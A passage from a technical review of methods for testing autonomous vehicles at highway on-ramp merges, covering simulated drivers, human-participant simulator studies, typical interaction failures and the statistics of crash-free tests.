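If the simulated driver is too dangerous, an AV may yield early and still get hit, so researchers could reject a good system or make it so cautious that it waits at the end of the ramp. A simulated driver who prevents every crash, or who crashes regardless of what the AV does, also makes it hard to compare two AVs because both will look equally good or equally bad.

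Conventional traffic simulations also tend to make drivers too safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that standard car-following and lane-changing models describe crash-free driving, so they cannot produce realistic dangerous events on their own. The paper keeps the Intelligent Driver Model but gives every simulated driver a small probability, at each time step, of temporarily failing to notice another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. The simulated crashes therefore result from inattention, a major cause of real crashes.

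Choosing how often these lapses should happen is difficult. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) estimates how much each kind of error contributes to each type of crash, then adjusts the error rates until the simulated mix of crashes is as close as possible to the real one. Doubling an error rate does not always double the resulting crashes, so the adjustment requires small steps, with new simulations each time.

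The match with real crash rates is limited evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically. The 2025 paper sets their error rates using Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) checks the simulated crash rate against Michigan data from the same years. The rates would likely agree even if the simulated drivers made the wrong mistakes in the wrong situations. Data from another state or a later period would be a stronger check, and a merging test would need data on ramp crashes.

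Simulated drivers that crash as often as real ones may still behave unrealistically just before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that real drivers brake and swerve in various ways before a collision, and criticises existing simulations of dangerous encounters for unrealistic behaviour. A simulated highway driver who notices the AV late should still brake hard once they see it. If they continue at full speed, the test will include crashes that a real driver would have avoided and exaggerate the severity of the rest.

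## Testing an autonomous vehicle against human participants

A simulated driver can brake late or crash, but it reacts only in the ways its model allows and can't report that the AV was confusing. Researchers therefore have people drive the other car, usually in a driving simulator. The researchers have to choose what controls the AV and what to tell participants about it.

### Scripts, hidden drivers and working controllers

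The simplest choice is a pre-programmed AV, which makes the same movements whatever the participant does. In *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024) used one at simulated motorway on-ramps. Each of 27 British participants merged next to a vehicle on the motorway and later met a vehicle merging into their own lane. The other vehicle braked, accelerated or held its speed, and was sometimes labelled as automated. Like an earlier group of German drivers, the participants preferred a merging vehicle to slow down. When they were merging themselves, the British drivers had no clear preference about what the motorway vehicle should do.

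Researchers can use a scripted AV to learn how people interpret a particular movement, because every participant sees the same one. But a scripted AV cannot show whether real driving software would have chosen that movement or noticed the participant's response. If a participant brakes to let the AV in and the script makes the AV brake too, the misunderstanding is not evidence of how any driving software would behave.

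A second option is a *Wizard-of-Oz* design, in which a hidden person drives the supposed AV. The vehicle can now respond, so researchers can study how people drive when they believe the other vehicle is automated. But researchers cannot use this design to find faults in driving software, because a person makes the decisions.

Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, used a hidden human driver as a benchmark. They told 30 participants that computers controlled all the other cars. In half of the drives, a person in another room controlled the car that participants had to judge. In the other half, i4Driving, a model of human drivers meant for simulated traffic, controlled it. In one of three scenarios, this car merged from a ramp about half a second ahead of the participant. Participants described its behaviour aloud as they drove.

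Half of the participants commented that the model failed to merge. When they sped up to keep it out, it drove along the shoulder or disappeared at the end of the ramp. The disappearance was a technical fault, but the model also chose its gap without considering vehicles approaching from behind. Participants who only watched recordings could not have provoked this failure. Twelve participants also complained that the car came down the ramp too fast. The researchers had caused this by raising its entry speed to make the two cars meet.

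After each drive, participants rated how realistic the car's behaviour was compared with a human driver's. Tang and colleagues treated high ratings as guesses that a human was driving and low ratings as guesses that the model was. By this measure, 67% of the guesses were right, and the researchers conclude that participants could not reliably tell the two apart. Their published table lists 108 of the classified drives as human, but the human drove only 90, so the labels are probably swapped. If so, participants rated the human as realistic in 68 of 79 drives (86%) and the model in 40 of 77 (52%).

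Researchers can test the AV's own decisions only with a working controller. Because the controller responds to what each participant does, the AV behaves slightly differently for each one, which makes it harder to trace a participant's reaction to a particular movement of the AV. The software must also run in real time, and researchers may have to adapt it to the simulator.

Earlier tests of this kind were limited. Scarì and colleagues note that Sadigh and colleagues originally tested their influential controller with eight people, in a simulator with a top-down view. A more thorough test at intersections had 24 participants, but each interacted with the AV only three times.

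### What to tell the participants

Participants who know they are facing an AV respond both to its driving and to their beliefs about AVs. Scarì and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed AVs more closely or accepted smaller gaps, often because they trusted the AVs or expected them to be predictable. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite work suggesting that drivers may take advantage of labelled AVs because they expect them to be passive.

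The label had little effect on the British participants. They rated labelled and unlabelled vehicles much the same, except for how cooperative a vehicle braking on the ramp seemed, and kept the same distance from both. In the earlier German experiment, drivers kept a larger distance from labelled vehicles in one of the two situations. The label's effect may therefore depend on the country and on who is merging.

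Hiding the AV's identity from participants gives a cleaner comparison with human drivers and matches real encounters in which a driver can't tell what controls the other car. But many people would recognise a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof, and such a test can't show whether they would try to force their way past it.

Researchers can separate the effect of an AV's driving style from the effect of people's beliefs about AVs by varying both. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at a T-junction that varied the AV's driving style and whether participants could distinguish it from human-driven cars. If people respond differently to the same driving style once they recognise the AV, their beliefs must be affecting their response. Scarì and colleagues suggest a simpler version for future merging tests,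 in which researchers tell one group about the AV but not another.

Deception also has to last until the final measurement, because a participant who works out the truth halfway through is effectively under different experimental conditions from then on. Tang and colleagues waited until participants had finished every drive and questionnaire before showing them the hidden driver's simulator.

### The Delft experiment with a working controller

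Scarì and colleagues tested ten pairs of people in merges against each other and against an AV. Both participants in a pair wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the road from inside their cars, and they drove with steering wheels and pedals. Noise-cancelling headphones kept them from talking. The researchers told them that they would only encounter each other.

According to the thesis behind the study, *An Evaluation of the Merging Interaction between Humans and Interaction-Aware Vehicles* (Scarí, 2024), the AV used the 2018 controller from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, which estimates a driver's style during the encounter. The researchers adapted the controller to the simulator.

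The road had one highway lane and a merging lane, with a speed limit of 80 km/h. Cruise control brought both cars to the start of the merging lane while the participants only steered. A road sign and a sound then signalled that they had full control. After ten practice merges, each participant drove ten merges in each of four conditions, in random order. They drove either on the highway or on the ramp, and faced either the other participant or the AV. This gave 200 trials per condition.

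| Participant's position | Collisions with a human | Collisions with the AV | Merging order with the AV | Time spent looking at the AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 2 | 5 | No significant difference | Significantly longer |
| Ramp | 1 | 6 | Participant merged in front less often (p = 0.024) | Significantly longer |

The highway vehicle usually stayed in front, whether the AV or a human was driving it. When the merging car crossed the line, participants felt safe less often and unsafe more often with the AV than with a human. Scarì and colleagues did not statistically test how these ratings changed during a merge.

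In the questionnaire afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. The AVs were green and grey, and the participants' own cars were yellow and blue. The 13 rated the difference 3.75 out of 5 on average. One complained that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others called the AVs aggressive, abrupt or reckless.

Scarì and colleagues argue that a researcher who looked only at collisions and merging order would have rated the AV about as good at merging as a person, because the difference in collisions was not statistically significant and the AV changed the merging order only slightly. Measures of looking time and perceived safety showed that drivers found the AV harder to deal with.

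Of the 13 participants who noticed a difference, seven said they became more cautious, for example by leaving more room or letting the AV go first. Five said they took the initiative, such as by speeding up to get past it. These adjustments may have prevented some crashes, which could explain why the outcomes looked acceptable.

The outcomes were also less similar than that conclusion implies. Drivers on the ramp merged in front of the AV significantly less often, and the AV was in 11 of the 14 collisions. The collision rates depend on how one counts the trials. Each merge between two participants belongs to both human conditions, because one participant drives on the highway and the other on the ramp, so the design contains only 200 such merges. Participants collided with each other in three of these 200 merges (1.5%), compared with 11 collisions in 400 merges (2.75%) for the AV.

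This experiment was too small to show that the two rates are the same. Researchers would need roughly 770 merges with each kind of partner to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, if every merge were independent. In practice they would need more, because several merges by one person provide less information than the same number by different people.

### How well the Delft result holds up

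The virtual cars had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see a car beside or behind them. This probably affected looking times with both kinds of partner, so it does not by itself explain why people looked longer at the AV. It could still have exaggerated the difference, because a driver with mirrors might track an erratic car with quick glances. The headsets were tiring, which may have reduced head movements in later trials, but the random order should have spread that effect across the conditions. Because Scarì and colleagues report total looking time, part of the difference may come from longer merges.

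The adapted controller is a more serious problem. The original used a very simple model of how a car moves. Scarì and colleagues replaced that model with one that suited their simulator, changed the limits on acceleration and steering, and retuned the weights that the AV uses to compare plans. One participant described the AVs as skidding, which sounds more like a problem with the car's handling or the tuning than with the idea of predicting human responses. The AV's planner also ran on a separate computer, and any network delay between the two could have slowed the AV's responses. The experiment shows that people had trouble with this version of the controller, but it doesn't show which part was responsible.

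Colour made the AVs easier to discuss afterwards, but it also let participants recognise them while driving. One participant described using a car's colour to anticipate dangerous behaviour and overtake the car. By the later trials, some drivers were therefore reacting to what they had learned about green and grey cars as well as to the current merge. Asking about colours in the questionnaire may also have prompted people to remember differences. Giving the human-driven cars several colours as well would have shown how many people report a difference when there is none.

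The researchers left the 14 collisions out of the later analysis to focus on typical merges. This probably makes the AV look better, since 11 of the collisions involved the AV and only three came from the human comparison. Scarì (2024) released the data publicly in *Data underlying the MSc. thesis*, so other researchers can check how much the omission matters.

Most participants were students or researchers at the university, with an average age of about 26, and they already knew about AVs and their algorithms. They may have been quicker than other drivers to notice odd behaviour or suspect that a computer was driving. Older drivers might have noticed less but found the same behaviour harder to handle.

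The researchers tested a modified 2018 research controller in a simulator, not any company's current driving system, so their results don't describe AVs now in service. They also caution against generalising to other controllers. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* cites Waymo's figure of 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas, but learning how people experience merging with those vehicles would require testing Waymo's own software. The measures used in the Delft study could still show whether a newer AV also achieves acceptable outcomes while making drivers uneasy.

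### Three yielding policies at an intersection

The Delft experiment compared one AV with people, so it could not show which kind of AV behaviour drivers prefer. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared three yielding policies in virtual reality, at intersections with yield signs on both approaches, where cars cross or turn instead of joining a lane. Of the 56 New York City residents recruited, six stopped because of motion sickness. The other 50 each drove 12 trials, one for every combination of four layouts and three policies.

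Each of the three AVs first matched the participant's speed. One then always tried to yield by slowing down and approaching the intersection at a low, steady speed. Another never yielded. The third was responsive, and used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to cross. If it decided not to cross, it kept slowing down and checking again.

Participants found the responsive AV less stressful and hesitated less around it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to behaviour that was both responsive and familiar. Their design cannot separate the two, because the other AVs had neither quality. Testing an AV that responded promptly but in an unfamiliar way would help show which one matters.

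*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, the 2026 follow-up, uses the same drives. Adding up its trial counts shows how strongly each policy affected who entered the intersection first:

| AV policy | Participant first | AV first | Share with participant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 10 | 185 | 5% |
| Responsive | 116 | 84 | 58% |
| Always tries to yield | 151 | 48 | 76% |

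Even the AV that always tried to yield went first in about a quarter of the trials, so slowing down was evidently not enough to get every driver to go first. On a ramp, the same misunderstanding could cause both cars to slow down as the merging lane runs out.

The follow-up also tries to predict how hard participants would accelerate or brake. Its *response map* is a formula fitted to both cars' movements over three seconds, with a half-second delay for the driver's reaction:

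predicted acceleration = weighted sum of the driver's recent positions + weighted sum of the AV's recent positions + constant

The researchers divided the trials into 42 groups by layout, right of way, AV policy and which car went first. Of these, 31 had enough data, and 19 showed the expected pattern: drivers braked as the AV came close and accelerated as it cleared the way. In one layout where both cars turned left and the AV went first, drivers braked near the responsive and yielding AVs but accelerated behind the AV that never yielded, because it was already leaving the intersection.

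The formula's accuracy is hard to judge from the published check. The mean squared error was below 1 in every group, but this is a very weak test. Acceleration runs from −1 to 1, so a formula that always predicted zero would also have an error of at most 1. The maps are more useful for describing how drivers responded than for showing that the formula can predict their responses.

An AV that never yields when merging from a ramp might also make the highway driver brake less, because the driver can see early that the AV is going first. But a merging AV stays directly ahead of the highway driver, whereas cars usually separate after an intersection. If the AV enters slowly, the highway driver has to brake even if the AV's intention was clear.

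### Following automated trucks near ramps

AVs can also change how people drive when the two aren't competing to merge. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* studies this effect over longer drives. Its 63 participants drove a simulated motorway with three weaving sections, each running 1.5 km from an on-ramp to an off-ramp. Each participant drove on one of four lane layouts, three of which had a lane reserved for automated vehicles. They completed drives with up to four different shares of automated trucks, from 20% to 80% of the simulated vehicles, in random order. The analysis covers 241 drives.

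The researchers measured how much of their following time drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. This share fell from 28.5% with the fewest automated trucks to 18.1% with the most. It fell because drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and the time they spent following trucks rose from 8% of their following time at the lowest level to 48% at the highest. Their behaviour towards each type of vehicle did not detectably change, so the drop is not evidence that the trucks made people more careful.

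In drives that included both cars and trucks, participants kept these short gaps for 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars and 13.2% of the time they spent behind trucks. If those two rates had stayed fixed, the change in the mix of vehicles would have reduced the overall share from about 27% to 21%, which accounts for roughly six of the ten percentage points. The rest is small enough to be chance, although drivers may also have become slightly more cautious.

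Every truck in the simulator was automated and 15 metres long, so the longer gaps could be a response to automation, size or both. A truck's rear also looks large in a headset, and people tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality. Earlier studies on real roads, by contrast, found that drivers followed light trucks and vans more closely than they followed cars. The same trucks with human drivers would have made a useful comparison.

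Stable differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while the trucks, lane layouts and order of the drives together accounted for 2–10%. This is a strong reason for a merging test to recruit more people instead of only running more merges with the same 20.

The choice of participants also matters. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* reports that a higher share of defensively driven AVs changed the lane-changing behavior of aggressive and moderate drivers but had no significant effect on defensive drivers. An experiment that recruited mostly defensive drivers could easily have missed the effect.

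## The interaction failures a merging test can expose

An AV may stop at the end of a ramp because it was waiting for a larger gap, started to merge and then abandoned the attempt, or lost track of the lane markings. Each fault is in a different part of the software, so a developer needs to know which one occurred. The table lists seven ways an AV can fail to work out with a human driver who goes first.

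| Failure | Starting conditions that provoke it | Sign in the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for certainty | Short merging lane, steady traffic, gaps slightly too small | AV slows as the lane runs out and ignores gaps that people would take |
| Assuming the other driver will yield | Highway driver who holds speed, level with the AV or just behind | AV carries on although the other car has not slowed, then someone brakes hard |
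| Both yield or both go | Level start, equal speeds, unclear priority | Both speeds rise or fall together and neither car gains ground |
| Changing plan too late | Nearly level start, so that going first and going second look equally good | AV reverses its acceleration after the other driver has responded |
| Unreadable movement | Long lane that allows very gentle speed changes | Drivers respond late, or respond differently to the same movement |
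| Misjudging a speed difference | One car catching up, both due to arrive together | Adequate gap at the merge point, then hard braking behind it |
| Inviting exploitation | The same drivers meeting a recognisable AV many times | Drivers yield less often in later trials |

### Waiting until the lane runs out

Suppose an AV merges in front only when it is 95% sure that the highway driver is cooperative. In the earlier example with two types of driver, a cooperative driver eases off in 60% of time steps and a selfish one in 20%. If the driver eases off three times in a row, the probability of "cooperative" rises from 50% to 96%. But even a cooperative driver holds speed in 40% of steps, and each of those lowers the probability. On average, the AV needs about nine steps to reach 95% certainty when the driver is cooperative. With one-second steps at 25 m/s, that takes about 220 metres, the length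 of the longest exiD merging lane described earlier. Requiring 99% certainty would take more than 300 metres.

Collision counts do not reveal failures to merge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated on-ramp episodes with each of several driving methods. Three methods had no collisions but left 10% to 14% of merges uncompleted. The paper does not give the cause, but episodes normally ended after 40 seconds, so some of these AVs may still have been waiting to merge. Counting only completed merges would miss collisions. One method, in which a rule-based driver took over in dangerous moments, completed 89% of its merges but avoided collisions in only 48% of episodes.

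An AV can also wait too long because it does not notice that someone has made room. Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, argues in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that a vehicle should be able to accelerate quickly when people make space for it. She points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so stopping also affects everyone nearby. To test for this, the highway driver can open a gap at a fixed moment while a tester measures how long the AV takes to use it.

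### The freezing robot

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argued that better predictions are not enough to fix excessive caution. They studied robots in crowds, where a planner can rate every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes a pointless detour, which they called the *freezing robot problem*.

When a planner forecasts each person's movement separately, the forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach, until the places where people might be cover every route. Engineers had tried to fix this with more accurate forecasts. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains why a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of where everyone will walk. If people are coming towards it shoulder to shoulder, and the forecast does not include anyone stepping aside, there is no path between them. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a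 wall while moving out of people's way.

The same thing can happen on a ramp. Suppose highway cars are travelling at 25 m/s with 15 metres between them. A 4.5-metre AV that wants 10 metres in front and behind needs a gap of 24.5 metres. If the AV correctly predicts that every driver will hold speed while it stays on the ramp, it will never find one. But if the driver behind the gap responds to the AV by slowing at 1 m/s², the gap will be large enough in 4.4 seconds.

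Trautman and Krause's answer was to predict the robot and the people jointly. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give the formula, which in words is:

probability of a set of paths ∝ product of each path's own probability × product of a closeness factor for every pair at every moment

closeness factor = 1 − α × e^(−distance ÷ 2h²)

The factor is small when two paths come close together, which makes near-collisions unlikely in the model. The constant α sets the strength of this effect, and h sets the safety margin. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and calculates again. Because this set may include people moving apart, the robot can plan to go through a space that is still closed.

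Trautman and colleagues tested joint prediction in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot travelled six metres through the crowd in 488 completed runs. A planner without joint prediction behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version, which performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. An operator always stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd, but the results are still good evidence that joint prediction helps at walking pace. They do not show how well it would work on a highway, where a driver at 30 m/s has much less time to make room than a pedestrian does.

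Joint prediction can also make a planner too optimistic. Suppose separate forecasts give the AV a 50% chance of merging in front and the highway driver a 20% chance of making room. Suppose also that the closeness factor is 0.05 when the AV merges and the driver holds speed, and 1 otherwise. Merging while the driver holds speed then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, and merging while the driver makes room has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Given that the AV merges, the predicted chance that the driver makes room is therefore 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or 83%. The figure has risen from 20% before the driver has done anything, only because the model is built on the assumption that people avoid collisions. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the prediction being correct, and that it presumably is not.

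### Assuming that the other driver will yield

Simulations show that this optimism can be dangerous at an on-ramp. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, August 2026) compared five planners in 20 runs each. The approaching driver ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five planners used the same neural network for predictions and the same method for choosing a path, so they differed mainly in how they predicted the other driver's response.

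| How the planner predicted the other driver | Collisions | Average time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without considering the AV's plan | 2 (10%) | 11.5 s | 1.5 m/s |
| Responding to the AV's previous plan only | 5 (25%) | 7.8 s | 2.5 m/s |
| One most likely response to each possible plan | 4 (20%) | 7.5 s | 2.4 m/s |
| Several responses to each plan, with fixed probabilities | 3 (15%) | 9.1 s | 2.2 m/s |
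| Several responses to each plan, with changing probabilities (the proposed method) | 0 | 8.3 s | 2.5 m/s |

The first planner was overcautious and slow, and still collided twice. The next three predicted how the other driver would respond to the AV's moves, and collided in 15 to 25% of runs. Mustafa and colleagues say these planners overestimated how cooperative the other driver would be. When a planner predicts what a driver would do if the AV went first, the natural prediction is that the driver would brake to avoid a crash. Training on recorded traffic may reinforce this prediction. People often merge in front only after seeing the other driver make room, so a network trained on recordings could learn that merging in front makes drivers yield.

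The proposed planner probes the other driver for a reaction, as the 2018 controller that estimates a driver's style did. For each plan it considers, it samples several possible responses and updates their probabilities at each step of the predicted merge. A plan that would soon reveal whether the driver is yielding leaves less uncertainty about where the other car will be, which usually lowers the estimated collision risk. The planner therefore tends to favour such plans without the separate reward for learning that the 2018 controller used. In one run with an uncooperative driver, it inferred that the driver would not yield and waited until the lane was safe.

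This is a promising remedy, but 20 runs are too few to establish that it is safe. A planner that collided in 10% of merges would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 without a collision. The average speeds were all under 10 km/h, which is closer to a traffic jam than to a highway merge. The other drivers followed a merge-reactive version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which brakes by formula, so the runs don't test whether a person might mistake a probe for a decision to merge.

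Mustafa and colleagues also tested the planners on a left turn across oncoming traffic. The planner that considered only the most likely response had been overconfident on the ramp. On the left turn, it sometimes waited unnecessarily, and 20% of its runs ended in deadlock. Testers should therefore be wary of calling a planner cautious or aggressive after trying it in only one layout.

A test can expose excessive optimism in a merging AV only if some of the highway drivers refuse to yield. An AV on the highway can make the same mistake by trusting other drivers to respect its priority, as the simulated drivers did when another driver ignored a give-way sign.

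### Both yielding, both going

If two drivers are level at the same speed and brake equally, they stay level. Suppose both are travelling at 25 m/s beside a 200-metre merging lane. They brake at 2 m/s² for two seconds, then each sees the other slowing and accelerates at the same rate for two seconds. They are back at 25 m/s, still side by side, and have used up 92 metres of the lane. A second round would leave them with 16 metres. If only one car had braked for the first two seconds, it would by then have been 4 metres behind and travelling 4 m/s slower than the other.

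Barry Brown, a researcher at Stockholm University who films self-driving cars in the United States, describes a similar pattern at four-way intersections. The cars stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they then set off at the same time as another car and stop again. At an intersection this mostly wastes time, but a ramp driver who keeps stopping and starting will run out of lane.

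The problem may be worse when the same software drives both vehicles. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports on Waymo robotaxis that blocked one another. Ahmed Banafa, the technology expert it interviews, says that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion in close quarters. Two identical AVs in identical positions would probably make the same choice at the same time. A tester can look for this by starting two copies of an AV level with each other, then giving one a small lead to see how large a lead is needed to settle which goes first.

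### Changing plan after the other driver has responded

In simulations using the 2024 model of belief and risk, the left driver in one pair came to a complete stop in 2 of 10 trials of one starting condition. The cars were due to reach the merge point together, with the left car starting ahead and the right car 0.8 m/s faster. According to Siebinga and colleagues, the left driver first accelerated and the right driver braked in response, but the left driver had meanwhile switched to braking too. With both cars slowing, the only safe option was for the left driver to stop. They suggest that the cause may be the simulated drivers' errors in judging speed or the way they turn the other car's movement into a belief.

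Something similar happened on a real street. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes a study of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In one video, a self-driving car slows for a family at the kerb. The adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they finally start to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. The researchers found that the cars had particular trouble knowing when to yield. People choose which drives to film and upload, so the videos can show how such failures unfold but not how common they are.

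An AV that planned to go first should give way if the highway driver suddenly accelerates, so a tester needs to check what happened before a change of plan to judge whether it was a fault. If the other driver was already making room and nothing else had changed, the AV probably switched because the two plans had almost equal scores. Repeating the merge from a few centimetres further forward or back can confirm this, because an AV with that problem may choose differently each time.

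### Movements that others cannot read

A human driver may be unable to tell what an AV intends even when its plan is consistent. Suppose the AV accelerates at 0.3 m/s² when it intends to merge in front and brakes at 0.3 m/s² when it intends to merge behind. After two seconds, the two plans differ by only 1.2 metres in position and 1.2 m/s in speed. If it accelerated or braked at 1.5 m/s², the differences would be 6 metres and 6 m/s. Gentle driving is more comfortable for passengers, but the other driver has to wait longer to see which plan the AV is following. Participants in the Delft experiment complained of an AV that did not seem to know what it wanted.

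People also read meaning into movements that have none. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes a video in which a human driver takes the gap between two self-driving cars as a polite invitation to merge, when the car behind was only keeping its normal safe distance. In another video, a Tesla on Autopilot fails to recognise a driver's courteous gesture and cuts that driver off. A test of whether an AV recognises drivers' signals might miss cases where drivers misread the AV, and vice versa.

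Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, argues that drivers combine different elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and express preferences. To test how readable an AV's movements are, researchers could stop recordings of its merges after two seconds and ask people whether it will go first. The same test with human-driven cars would show how many correct answers to expect. If people guess correctly much more often for the human drivers, the problem is the AV's movements, even if its merges ended well.

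### Misjudging speed differences

Suppose an AV enters the highway at 22 m/s, 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, and then holds its speed. The AV has estimated the car's speed at 26 m/s. If that were correct, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would need to brake at about 0.6 m/s² to avoid a collision. At 30 m/s, the same driver needs to brake at 4 m/s², seven times as hard, although the gap at the merge point is 20 metres in both cases.

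People may underestimate speed differences too, which is one possible explanation for the Delft results. The image of an approaching car grows at a rate proportional to its closing speed divided by the square of its distance, so at the same closing speed it grows only a quarter as fast at 60 metres as at 30. An AV that measures speed perfectly could therefore still wrongly expect a human driver to brake in time.

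To isolate this failure, a researcher can keep the projected headway constant and change only the speed difference. If the AV behaves the same way every time, it is probably ignoring relative speed, as the language models partly did in the Delft scenario. The researcher should then be able to tell from the AV's records whether it measured the speed wrongly or gave a correct measurement too little weight.

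### Learning to exploit a vehicle that always yields

A driver who expects an AV to yield has little reason to make room for it. With the payoffs in the earlier go-or-yield game, the highway driver does better by going if the merging vehicle goes less than 20% of the time. Suppose a driver starts with no idea what AVs do and estimates the chance that the next one will go as (times AVs went + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2). The estimate is 50% before the first encounter and 17% after four in which the AV yielded. The driver would then go every time, as long as AVs kept yielding.

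There is much more evidence that this could happen than that it does happen on real roads. Participants in the New York study went first far more often with the AV that always tried to yield than with the one that never did, but the totals do not show whether anyone learned over time to take advantage of the yielding.

Waymo's cars have apparently become less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a robotaxi making an illegal U-turn in front of a police officer and his partner while they were discussing how the cars had started to drive more like people. More assertive driving might make an AV harder to exploit, but breaking traffic rules does not help other drivers predict who will go first at a ramp.

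A test for exploitation needs participants who meet the same AV many times and can recognise it. Random order and unmarked cars help in most experiments but would hide the effect here. Researchers could compare each driver's first ten merges with the AV to their last ten, and do the same for merges with a human partner. Drivers who yield less to both over time may simply have become bolder in the simulator, but those who yield less only to the AV have probably learned that it will give way.

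### Sensing and mapping errors that look similar

Some AVs stop in traffic for reasons unrelated to other drivers. Brown mentions self-driving cars that blocked traffic in San Francisco because of fog. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society discusses Waymo vehicles that stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a power outage in the city. Its author had earlier asked what such a vehicle does while it waits for remote assistance. To a driver in the next lane, a car waiting for help would look the same as one that could not decide whether to go.

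Robotics researchers make a similar distinction between a frozen robot and a lost one. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot is lost when it is too uncertain of its position to locate itself on the map. Crowds can cause both problems at once because people block the robot's path and its view of landmarks. Heavy traffic at a ramp could do the same to an AV. A truck alongside may close the gap and hide the lane markings and the cars behind it.

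Rerunning the merge in simulation can help separate the causes. The tester can first repeat it with the highway empty. If the AV still stops, the fault isn't in how it interacts with other drivers, because there are none. Next, the tester can restore the traffic and give the AV the true position and speed of every vehicle, as Yan and colleagues did throughout their simulations. If the AV no longer hesitates, sensing was probably the cause.

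Map errors need a different check, because an AV with perfect information about other vehicles may still have the wrong position for the end of the lane. The tester can move the highway vehicle's starting point by 20 metres. If the AV still stops at the same place on the road every time, it is probably responding to its map, but if its stopping point shifts with the other car, it is more likely to be responding to the driver.

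## What a passed merging test shows about real highways

Suppose an AV makes 200 merges in a test without a collision. If the trials are independent and the AV's true collision rate is p per merge, the probability of that result is:

chance of no collisions = (1 − p)²⁰⁰

If the AV collided in 1.5% of such merges (p = 1.5%), the chance of a test without a collision would be just under 5%. The test is therefore good evidence that the AV's collision rate in such merges is no more than about 1.5%, but it does not rule out any lower rate. Statisticians call this 1.5% the upper limit at 95% confidence. For any test without a collision, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

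Human drivers crash far less often than that. Official statistics do not count merges, so any human rate per merge is a rough estimate. Vehicles travel about 1.1 trillion miles a year on American freeways. If drivers travel 15 miles each time they join one, they make about 73 billion merges a year. Police-reported ramp crashes involved 321,184 vehicles in 2023, which would be about 4 vehicles per million merges.

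The 15-mile figure is a guess, and halving or doubling it gives a rate of 2 to 9 per million. The crash count also includes exit-ramp crashes and leaves out unreported ones. But even if the true rate were ten times the estimate, 1.5% would still be more than 300 times as high.

A developer would need about 680,000 merges without a crash to show, with the same confidence, that an AV crashes at most 4.4 times per million merges. An AV twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing that many without a crash. Allowing a few crashes would make the test fairer but require even more merges.

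Road testing on the usual scale includes too few merges to show that a vehicle matches the human rate. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing. If all of those miles were on freeways, with one merge every 15 miles, they would include about 3,300 merges. A clean record would give an upper limit of 0.09%, about 200 times the estimated human rate. California also requires a structured safety case, so the mileage is not the only evidence.

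The trials in an experiment are rarely independent either. If 20 people each merge ten times, one participant's merges tend to resemble each other:

effective trials = trials ÷ [1 + (merges per person − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 merges provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. In a simulation without randomness, running the same merge 1,000 times provides no more information than running it once.

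Finding a fault takes much less testing. If an AV wrongly changes its plan in 5% of level starts, 100 such starts have a 99% chance of showing the error at least once. A single failure proves that the fault exists, and the developer can then rerun that merge to look for the cause. Clean trials can't prove that the AV has no faults, no matter how many it completes.

### From simulated merges to real ones

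Testing mostly difficult merges reduces the number of trials needed, but researchers then have to weight the results, as described earlier. This table shows how much the weights matter, using invented numbers:

| Starting condition | Share of test | Share of real merges | Collision rate in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 97% | 0% |
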